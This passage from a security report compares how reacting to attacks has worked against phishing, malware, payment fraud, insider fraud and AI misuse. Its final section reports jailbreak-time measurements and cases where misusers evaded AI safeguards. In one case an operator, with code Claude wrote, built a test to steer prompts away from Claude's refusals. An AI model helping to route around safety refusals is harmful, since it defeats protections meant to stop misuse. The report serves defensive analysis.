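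Not every click leads to a theft, however, and the volunteers' emails didn't have to get past a strong filter first. A model can imitate a bank's email perfectly, but the phisher still has to send it from somewhere and link to a site that isn't the bank's. Providers will probably have to rely more on where an email comes from and where it links, and less on its wording.

### Why reacting worked better against spam

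Bulk spam comes close to meeting the three conditions. Recipients can see what the filter missed and report it with one click, large providers can change a filter for all their users at once, and most missed spam wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time. The large providers did extremely well in the Storm study, measured by attack success rate. They also raised spammers' costs, because sending from their own servers stopped working and spammers had to run botnets instead. Total harm is harder to judge, because providers have to keep paying for filters and the servers that run them, and people whose email provider filters badly have benefited much less.

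Phishing meets the conditions less well. Victims often don't know they have been deceived until money disappears, so the most important reports arrive late. Blocklists are easy to change, but a 16-hour delay is too long for a 21-hour campaign. A low success rate is also less reassuring, because one employee's password may let an attacker into a whole company.

A company targeted by phishing needs more than a faster blocklist. It can give its staff security keys or passkeys, which check the website's address before logging the employee in and won't work on a fake site. An employee may still click the link and believe the page, but has no password to give away. This protection works only if the company also removes weaker ways to log in, since a phisher can otherwise ask for the old password.

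## Malware

Malware is software that harms the people whose computers it runs on, for example by stealing their passwords or locking their files until they pay. Anyone can recognise spam and report it, but most malware works unseen, so antivirus companies have to find it themselves among the harmless programs people run.

### A proof that no scanner is perfect

In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Fred Cohen describes a program he wrote in eight hours for a security seminar in November 1983. It copied itself into other people's programs on a shared computer. In five tests, it gave him full control of the system in under 30 minutes on average. A colleague, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a virus.

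Cohen proved that no detector can tell every virus from every harmless program. Like Pérez-Acle's later proof about gatekeepers, his relies on a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The program infects other files only if the detector answers "not a virus", so the detector is wrong either way.

This leaves plenty of room for a useful detector. A detector that flags Cohen's contradictory program makes a mistake, but it only blocks a program that does nothing. It could flag every program that contains a copy of the detector, and hardly any customers would notice. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number. The only policy he considered provably safe was isolation, in which users share nothing, and few people would give up that much. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans,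 2017) also recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

### Signatures and disguises

The simplest detectors look for signatures, patterns that appear in known malware. One of Cohen's example viruses puts the digits 1234567 at the start of each file it infects, so that it won't infect the same file twice. A scanner can stop it by refusing to run any file that begins with those digits. The attacker can then evade the scanner by changing the marker to 123456. Cohen concluded that defenders can detect any particular virus, and attackers can get around any particular detector.

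A virus can also change itself. Cohen described one that inserts useless statements, such as setting a variable equal to its own value, between its working instructions each time it copies itself. Attackers can repack malware by compressing or encrypting it and attaching a small program that restores it when it runs. Using a new encryption key changes nearly the whole file but not what it does. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) cites a Microsoft survey that counted more than 45,000 new variants of backdoors, trojans and bots in half a year.

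Behavioural detection defeats many of these disguises. The detector runs a suspicious file in a sandbox and records what it does, such as starting other programs or contacting a server. Repacked malware must unpack itself before it can do harm, so its behaviour still reveals it. But malware can wait for a particular date or command and do nothing suspicious in the sandbox. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list both unpacking and trigger-dependent behaviour among the things that no program can detect in every case. Cohen foresaw that an attacker who knows how much unusual activity sets off an alarm can infect files slowly enough to stay below that level.

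With cloud lookup, a server analyses files instead of the user's computer. The computer sends the server a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and the server looks for an existing result for that hash. Oberheide and colleagues tested this on a university network. The computers in one lab ran programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different ones, so the server nearly always had a result stored. Analysing a new file took about 1.3 seconds. The server also kept a copy of each file and a record of who had run it. If an antivirus company later identified a file as malware, staff could find every infected computer.

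Changing a single byte gives a file a new hash, so malware that mutates can evade a simple lookup of known hashes. But mutation also makes each copy rare, and *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) notes that some security products treat rare files as more suspicious. The attacker must therefore choose between a common file that scanners can match and a rare one that looks suspicious. Harmless new programs are also rare, so these products can flag them by mistake.

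### How detectors age

Oberheide and colleagues tested ten antivirus products on 7,220 pieces of malware collected over a year, using signatures from the day after collection ended. On average, a single product detected 82 per cent of the year's malware but only 52 per cent of the malware from the last day. All ten together detected 98 per cent of the year's malware and 88 per cent of the last day's.

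The table shows how much each extra product helped with malware from the last week. The right-hand column gives the rates to expect if the products made their mistakes independently.

| Products used together | Malware detected | Expected with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 84% |
| 3 | 84.8% | 93% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 99% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 99.99% |

The products often missed the same files, so pooling them helped much less than it might have. Pooling also adds false alarms, which the test couldn't measure because the collection contained only malware. If each product wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless programs, and the products erred independently, ten together would wrongly flag about 1 per cent.

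The researchers also went through a year of updates from one company, McAfee. Its product took an average of 48 days to detect a new piece of malware. But that average covers only the 5,147 pieces it eventually detected, and leaves out the other 29 per cent.

Machine-learning detectors also become less accurate over time as malware and ordinary programs change, a problem called concept drift. Researchers had reported nearly perfect F1 scores, up to 0.99, for detecting Android malware. The F1 score combines the share of malware that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) found that many of these tests had trained detectors on apps newer than some of those they were tested on. Researchers had mixed apps from different years and split them at random, so a detector could be trained on malware from 2016 and tested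 on a close relative from 2014. Some tests also included far too much malware, in one case 86 per cent of the apps, when a realistic share is about 10 per cent.

Pendlebury and colleagues repeated the tests on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. When the training and test apps both came from a mix of years, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32, and MaMaDroid caught only about a fifth of the malware.

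Retraining DREBIN each month helped. Before each round, the researchers added correct labels for the apps it had classified with the least confidence. They cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Apps labelled over two years | Days of work | DREBIN's average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
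| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |

Nine days of work over two years produced more than half of the possible improvement, so keeping a detector fairly current needn't take much work. But no amount of labelling brought the score back to 0.91. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the paper, also warns that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. These apps came from attackers in general, and someone trying to get past DREBIN in particular could probably have made its performance decline faster.

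### Attacks that nobody had noticed

Malware often gets into a computer through a flaw in legitimate software. Attackers sometimes use a flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it, which is called a zero-day attack. The software's maker may not know about the flaw, and antivirus companies have no signature for the attack.

Bilge and Dumitras measured how long zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws before they are disclosed, lasted. They took malicious files that the security company Symantec had linked to known flaws, and looked up when the same files had first appeared on any of 11 million computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 for which nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months.

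The real average may well be higher. The records began in February 2008, so some attacks could have started before then. The method also could not find flaws that were still secret, and it missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec already knew about, many of them because the malware mutated and the files no longer matched.

Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, as other criminals began using the same flaws. Antivirus companies can therefore prevent much of the harm, measured by number of victims, even if they learn about a flaw only at disclosure. This doesn't help the early victims, who may have the most to lose. One of the 18 flaws was among those used by Stuxnet, a worm aimed at industrial control systems.

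### Removing a whole class of flaw

Some of the most dangerous software flaws are mistakes in how a program uses memory. Suppose a program written in C reserves 64 bytes for a user's name but doesn't check how long the name is. An attacker who sends 200 bytes overwrites the memory after those 64 bytes, which may include the address of the code the program will run next. By choosing the bytes carefully, the attacker can take over the program. A similar flaw occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may by then contain the attacker's data.

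Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent these mistakes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code if it can't verify that memory will still be reserved when the program uses it. The finished program also checks lengths as it runs, and stops if it is about to write past the end of the reserved memory.

A compiler can enforce memory safety because engineers can state the rule exactly: a program may read and write only memory that it currently holds. The compiler doesn't need to know what the program is for or who might attack it. Like the verifier in the Linux kernel, it rejects some safe code. Nobody has an equally exact rule for what counts as malware. A program that encrypts every file on a disk could be ransomware or a tool for protecting a laptop from thieves, depending on who holds the key.

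Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019, and Google (2024) projected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it was below 20 per cent in 2025.

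The number fell even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages, because memory-safe languages kept developers from adding new memory-safety flaws while engineers gradually fixed the old ones. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, as it did in Google's simulation, five-year-old code has about a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. Google also made other improvements to its older code, so the languages may not account for the whole drop.

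Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, and people have had less time to look for flaws in the newer code, but the difference is too large for either to explain much of it. The flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, which makes up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code and lets developers do some things that the compiler can't check. Google fixed the flaw before release, and another protection in Android would have stopped attackers from using it.

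Unlike CaMeL, this structural defence seems to have made work easier. Changes written in Rust spent about 25 per cent less time in review than those in C++, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The teams chose which language to use for each job, so the comparison isn't an experiment.

Memory safety doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as forgetting to check a password, or stop people from installing malware themselves. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the break-ins that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 32 per cent of cases and by deceiving someone over the phone in 11 per cent.

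### AI and the race to patch

To use a flaw, attackers must first find it and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, examines how good Claude Mythos Preview is at both. Anthropic gave this model to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploit-writing and found the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

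It is less clear how much better the model is at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 major organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their average for 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on searching. In curl, widely used and heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools.

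The curl result is good news for defenders because it suggests that a thorough search can exhaust the flaws current tools can find, though better models may find more.

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws. The average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Google figures cited in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative time means that the attack began before the patch was available. These averages can mislead, though. If attackers exploited nine flaws 20 days after the patch and a tenth 250 days before it, the average would also be −7 days.

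*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers exploited 91 per cent of flaws within 48 hours when someone had published demonstration code for them. The fastest case took 35 minutes. Defenders are much slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to use, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

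AI can't explain most of the change up to 2025. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful break-ins that year still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. There is more evidence of AI's effect in 2026. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise investigated. One person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software, using two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into their first victim in under four hours. They then compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so no company could have cut off the attacker's access to it.

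Even fixing a flaw can help attackers. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports on a system designed to analyse a patch and work out how to attack computers that don't have it yet. Open-source developers usually keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready, but *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes one whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was ready, from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about.

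Suppose organisations install a patch at a steady rate, so that half have it after 87 days, half of the rest after another 87, and so on. The table shows how many days the average organisation would be open to attack, and how that number would change if half installed the patch within a week.

| When attacks begin | Half install the patch within 87 days | Half install it within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
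| 63 days after the patch | 76 days | Under 0.1 days |
| 2 days after the patch | 124 days | 8 days |
| 7 days before the patch | 133 days | 17 days |

The slow organisations are exposed for 75 per cent longer against the faster attackers in the bottom row than against those in the top row. If they installed patches within a week, they would cut their exposure time by 87 per cent, even against the fastest attackers. However, no organisation can avoid the seven days before the patch exists unless the software's maker finds the flaw first or never creates it.

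Faster discovery should therefore help defenders when a company searches its software before release and updates it automatically, as browser makers can, but it helps attackers when thousands of separate organisations have to install each patch themselves. At a median of 87 days, attackers probably gain more for now. The surge in discoveries may even make things worse for a while, because busy administrators will have more patches to install and attackers will have more to study.

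### How well reacting has worked

Antivirus companies are good at stopping old malware but poor at stopping new malware, and attackers can make old malware look new at almost no cost. Signatures, which identify known malware, therefore do little to raise an attacker's costs. Fixing software flaws does more, because attackers then need new ones. Bilge and Dumitras put the price of an unknown flaw at between $5,000 and $250,000 in 2012. Memory-safe languages should make such flaws rarer.

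Nobody has a reliable figure for total harm, but defenders have become better at limiting it. According to SecurityWeek, the median time intruders spent in a network before being detected fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025. Spies are harder to catch, with a median of 122 days in Mandiant's cases. Some kept access for nearly 400 days through devices such as routers, which can't run ordinary security software. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover such an intruder, they can no longer find out how the intrusion began.

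Of the three conditions, malware most clearly fails the first, because defenders often don't detect an attack until long after it has succeeded. Whether it meets the second depends on the defence, since a company can update a cloud database for all its customers at once but can't make them install a patch.

The third condition used to hold for most victims, who could clean an infected computer and restore their files from a backup. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now attack the backups too, which can force a company to pay or rebuild its systems. He recommends keeping backups in storage that nobody can alter, separate from the company's main login system, so that an intruder who has taken over everything else still can't destroy them.

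## Payment fraud and fraud by insiders

Payment fraud ranges from using a stolen card number to tricking someone into sending money. Most malware works unseen, but a fraudulent payment appears on the victim's bank statement, so the bank often hears about it from the victim. But the victim's report can take weeks, and the bank has to approve or refuse a card payment almost instantly.

### Scoring a payment

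Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on one that a payment company uses every day. When a customer tries to pay, the system checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. For an online purchase, it has a few milliseconds to do this. It then applies blocking rules that refuse payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. The real rules are secret, but one might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. The rules have to be quick, so they ignore the customer's history. They also have to be precise, because each wrong refusal turns away a real customer.

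The system approves everything else and then checks it more closely. It compares each payment with the customer's history, such as how much they usually spend and where they last used the card. Investigators write scoring rules for patterns they already know, such as payments on two continents within an hour. A classifier looks for combinations that no rule covers and estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent. Investigators then phone the owners of the most suspicious cards and block any card that a criminal has used. In this design, the score comes too late to stop the first fraudulent payment, but it can stop later ones.

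### Learning from late complaints

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested classifiers on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. In the larger of their two datasets, customers made about 185,000 payments a day, about 440 of them fraudulent. Fraud was therefore about 2,400 times as common as malicious conversations are in the billion-conversation example, which makes false alarms easier to manage. But the researchers assumed that investigators could check only 100 cards a day. For the other payments, the company must wait for a complaint. If none arrives within a set time, such as a month, it treats the payment as genuine.

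The company therefore has two kinds of label to learn from. The investigators' answers are recent, but they cover only cards the classifier had already flagged. The late labels cover every payment, but fraudsters may have changed their methods since those payments were made. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. The table shows how many of the 100 cards checked each day were fraudulent when late labels took 15 days to arrive.

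| What the classifier learned from | Sept 2013 to Jan 2014 | Aug 2014 to May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, one for each kind of label | 38 | 38 |
| Investigators' answers only | 35 | 36 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past 15 days (impossible in practice) | 27 | 31 |
| Both kinds of label mixed together | 25 | 25 |
| Late labels only | 24 | 24 |
| Old labels, with no updates | 20 | 23 |

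Retraining every day on late labels was hardly better than never retraining. Adding a separate classifier trained on the investigators' answers helped detect about 14 more fraudulent cards a day, though the answers covered only a tiny share of payments.

Speed was only part of the reason, because the classifier trained on investigators' answers also beat one trained on a complete set of recent labels. Many of the answers concern genuine payments that look fraudulent, which a classifier has to learn to recognise to choose the best 100 cards. The answers also covered 30 days rather than 15, which may have helped. In a similar test with a seven-day delay, the classifier trained only on investigators' answers was good at choosing 100 cards to check but the worst at ranking all payments by risk, so it would have been a poor choice for a company that wanted to act on every score.

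Learning from investigators also creates a blind spot. If a new kind of fraud gets low scores, nobody checks it, and the classifier learns nothing about it until customers complain. Investigators could check some cards with low scores just to learn from them. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) examines strategies for choosing what to label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check low-scoring cards, because each check would leave a riskier card unchecked. As in the hard games of online learning, the company would have to make some bad choices to get information. However, complaints eventually reveal many of the frauds that the classifier missed.

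### What chips made hard to copy

The data on a card's magnetic stripe stays the same from one use to the next, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. Criminals did this by hiding readers in cash machines and ticket machines. A chip uses a secret key, which never leaves the card, to compute a new code for each payment, and someone who records one code can't use it to produce the next. This structural defence against counterfeiting works however cleverly the criminal hides the reader.

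UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) attributes the fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to the adoption of chips, first in Britain and then in other countries. Criminals can still use a copied magnetic stripe in places that haven't adopted chips.

| Fraud on UK cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, losses | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Counterfeit cards, cases | 109,000 | 18,000 |
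| Remote purchases, losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| Remote purchases, cases | 1.4 million | 3.2 million |
| All card fraud, losses | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |
| All card fraud, per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

A chip doesn't protect remote purchases, where a criminal needs only the card's details. Remote purchases already accounted for 70 per cent of losses in 2016. That was about ten years after chips became standard in British shops, so the figures don't cover the period when criminals were most likely to be switching from counterfeit cards. Since then, the number of remote cases has more than doubled, but the average loss has fallen from £300 to £132, so criminals now have to misuse more than twice as many cards to steal about the same amount. That probably raises their costs, but card issuers also have to cancel and replace more than twice as many cards.

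### Tricking the person who pays

In 2020, the European Union began requiring strong customer authentication. Customers have to confirm many electronic payments with two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code sent to their phone, so a stolen card number alone is not enough to make these payments.

A joint report by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (2025) found less fraud on payments that used strong authentication, especially card payments. The difference was less clear for credit transfers, in which a customer sends money directly from a bank account. Many exemptions from strong authentication are for payments that should be low-risk, such as small ones, so authenticated card payments probably didn't have less fraud just because they were safer to begin with. But the report also found that new types of fraud often target exempt payments.

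Card fraud was also 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. This gap is harder to interpret because some of the fraud may have moved there, and a larger gap can mean that authentication prevented less fraud overall. Suppose cardholders make nine payments inside the area for every one outside, and criminals commit 900 frauds inside and 100 outside, so the rates are equal. Authentication then stops 600 of the frauds inside. If those criminals give up, the rate outside is three times the rate inside, and the total falls to 400 frauds. If they all switch to recipients outside the area, the rate outside is 21 times the rate inside, but the total is still 1,000.

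Criminals can also get the customer to authenticate the payment. According to UK Finance, some trick people into revealing one-time passcodes, then use them to buy things or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Other scams, in which the victim sends the money, account for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in Europe, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) notes that they are the main type of credit-transfer fraud in nearly every country that reported figures.

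Banks can make some of these scams harder by checking the name on the account. When a criminal poses as a solicitor and sends a home buyer new account details, the bank can warn the buyer that the name doesn't match. Scams that redirect payments in this way fell from over half of British losses from authorised payments in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. But a name check doesn't help someone who wants to pay a fake investment company and enters its real account name. Losses from fake investments, purchases, romances and advance fees rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. That figure includes some scams that began years earlier, because UK Finance counts a loss only when someone confirms the fraud.

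### When harm falls and when it moves

*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), a study of online shops, observes that fraudsters respond to a new defence by looking for another weakness or turning elsewhere. Total harm can still fall despite this displacement if the alternatives take more work, pay less or require skills that some criminals don't have. If an alternative is just as profitable, the harm only moves, and if criminals discover a better one, the harm can grow.

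The move from counterfeit cards to remote purchases seems to have left criminals worse off. British losses to card fraud fell by about a third as a share of spending between 2016 and 2025, though better scoring and authentication also contributed. Scams are more worrying because each victim can lose much more. In 2025, the average British case of authorised fraud cost about £2,300, compared with £158 for card fraud.

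Between 2020 and 2025, annual losses from unauthorised fraud in Britain fell by £80 million, while losses from authorised fraud rose by £156 million. Total losses rose by 6 per cent but fell in real terms, because prices rose much more. Nobody knows how many of the people who commit authorised fraud previously stole card details. Even if the whole £80 million had shifted to authorised fraud, it would account for only about half of the rise.

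Total payment fraud in Europe rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €4.2 billion in 2024. In 2024 it was still about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments, so strong authentication has helped to contain fraud without reducing it.

### Who pays for fraud

Whoever bears the losses from fraud has the most reason to prevent it. American card networks used this incentive to speed up the move to chips. Shops had little reason to buy chip terminals while banks covered the losses from counterfeit cards. From October 2015, those losses generally fell on whichever side, the bank or the shop, hadn't adopted chips.

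When a criminal uses a British card without permission, the bank nearly always refunds the customer, so the bank has a reason to invest in scoring transactions for fraud risk. Banks have less reason to delay suspicious transfers if their customers bear the loss. According to the European Banking Authority, customers bore about 85 per cent of losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying.

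Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund many scam victims, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost equally. This gives the receiving firm a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. In 2025, victims got back £354.3 million, or 61 per cent of their losses, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud victims get £243 million back* reports a drop in the kinds of fraud the policy covers, even though UK Finance's total rose. Both can be true if scams grew mainly where the policy doesn't apply, such as in payments abroad.

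City AM also reports that two-thirds of these scams started online. UK Finance, which represents the banks, wants social media and telecoms companies to do more to stop them. The banks would benefit from that, but a social media company that never has to refund a victim does have less reason to remove a fraudulent advert.

Card fraud meets the three conditions well. Customers report much of what the bank misses, the bank can change its scoring for every card at once, and it can afford to refund most losses. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, though that figure may count a criminal more than once if they were blocked several times. Detection and response has worked well here, and chips and authentication make the remaining fraud harder to commit. It works much less well against scams, because the customer passes every security check and may not realise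 for months that anything is wrong.

### Fraud by trusted staff

Shah and colleagues compare a possibly misaligned AI system to an untrusted insider. Employees who steal from their employer are also insiders. They already have access, often know which records their managers check, and may be able to change those records.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about fraud by insiders every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median time to detection was 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000. Frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, and those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.1 million.

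Tips revealed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. Automated monitoring of transactions revealed only about 3 per cent of the frauds, but those had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for frauds revealed by a tip and 24 months for those the employer learned of from the police.

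Tips may work so well because a fraudster can't change what colleagues have noticed. In 89 per cent of cases, the fraudster tried to hide the theft. In 39 per cent they created false paper documents, and in 19 per cent they entered false transactions in the accounting system. Software that monitors those records may be checking data the thief supplied.

ACFE also compared organisations that had particular controls with those that didn't.

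| Control | Organisations that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
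| Hotline for reports | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

The controls probably didn't cause all of these differences. A code of conduct is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Organisations with a code are probably better run in other ways and tend to have other controls too. A similar doubt applies to data monitoring, which about half of the organisations had but which revealed hardly any of the frauds. It may have deterred employees from stealing more, or it may just be common in organisations that are good at catching fraud.

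The sample also leaves out every fraud that nobody caught, so it can't show how long the typical fraud lasts. If monitoring catches clumsy thieves but misses careful ones, the survey will make monitoring look better than it is. Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated in the period, so the survey will miss much of the benefit of monitoring if it catches many frauds while they are small.

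Background checks give employers little assurance that the people they hire won't commit fraud. Employers had run checks on 64 per cent of the fraudsters in the survey, and 88 per cent of those checks found nothing suspicious. The checks may have kept out other dishonest applicants, who wouldn't appear in the survey because they weren't hired. But 85 per cent of the fraudsters had no known record of punishment or dismissal for fraud, so a more thorough search would have found nothing on most of them.

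Insider fraud fails the first condition because the employer may not detect it for a year, and by then much of the money has gone. More than half of the organisations recovered nothing. One case in five cost at least $1 million, which a large bank could survive but many small companies could not. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost a median of $475,000, compared with eight months and $50,000 for ordinary employees.

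Employers can limit what any one person can steal, for example by requiring a second person to approve each payment. This structural defence protects against a lone thief but fails if the second person is also involved. Nearly half of the frauds studied involved two or more people. The median loss was $324,000 when at least three people took part, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone. Both kinds of fraud lasted a median of 12 months, so the larger groups were not caught any sooner.

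## Misuse of AI models

The record on misuse of AI models covers only about three years, compared with decades for spam, malware and card fraud. Most of it comes from testers who attack models with the developers' agreement, and from companies describing the misusers they have caught.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models by trying to break them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness to get answers to requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to devise a new attack. The second attack took about 40 times as long to find, and the two had similar success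 rates (98 and 89 per cent).

That figure compares two unnamed models, and a different pair could give a very different figure. When AISI compared recent models from two providers, one took 30 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse and the other took at least ten times as long. The time also varied by topic, with one model taking five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

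The talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the improvement to companies' work on safeguards rather than to more capable models. AISI's data from a public attack contest support this, since a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Biology is also easier to defend than hacking, because fewer ordinary users need the answers that a strict filter would block.

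These times are for experts. AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack, though novices can also copy an existing one. Someone who gets an answer from a model may still be unable to do harm with it, since the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow.

Newer tests show the same unevenness. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's testers had got hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That would be a large improvement if other models' defences against hacking requests had been as weak as the 10-minute figure suggests, but the two tests may not be comparable.

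In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. No test with a limited budget can show that a model has no jailbreak. FAR.AI also drew up a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so companies with weaker defences could probably do much to catch up without inventing new ones.

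A working jailbreak is also becoming more valuable to attackers as models get better at hacking. In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measures the capabilities the safeguards need to block, not how well they block them.

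### What misusers did after a block

Anthropic found that within weeks of the ban in the chikungunya case, the operator was developing the platform again through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform used software to send biology prompts to other companies' models, and the operator added an automatic test that failed if a prompt Claude would refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator had described as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

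Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, was collecting answers to cybersecurity problems to train its own models. It started with Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged that those models' safeguards were weaker.

Other misusers changed their approach much less. A Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to help name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

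Misusers can also keep their method and switch to new accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three companies appear again in the September report. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

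Google's reports describe broader changes in attackers' methods. In 2025, state-sponsored attackers were posing as students in hacking competitions to get help from its Gemini models, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. Attackers might have made that change even without being blocked, because agents can do more of the work.

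Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This selection matters when judging whether bans work. Suppose a company bans 1,000 misusers, of whom 900 give up, 90 return unnoticed and 10 return and get caught again. Its report can describe only the 10 it caught again, and a reader might conclude that bans don't work. The report would look the same if 100 had given up and 890 had returned unnoticed.

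Larger collections have a similar problem. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse covers only the 832 accounts for which the company had enough detail to analyse the attackers' techniques, so it probably leaves out many people who were careful or whom the company stopped early.
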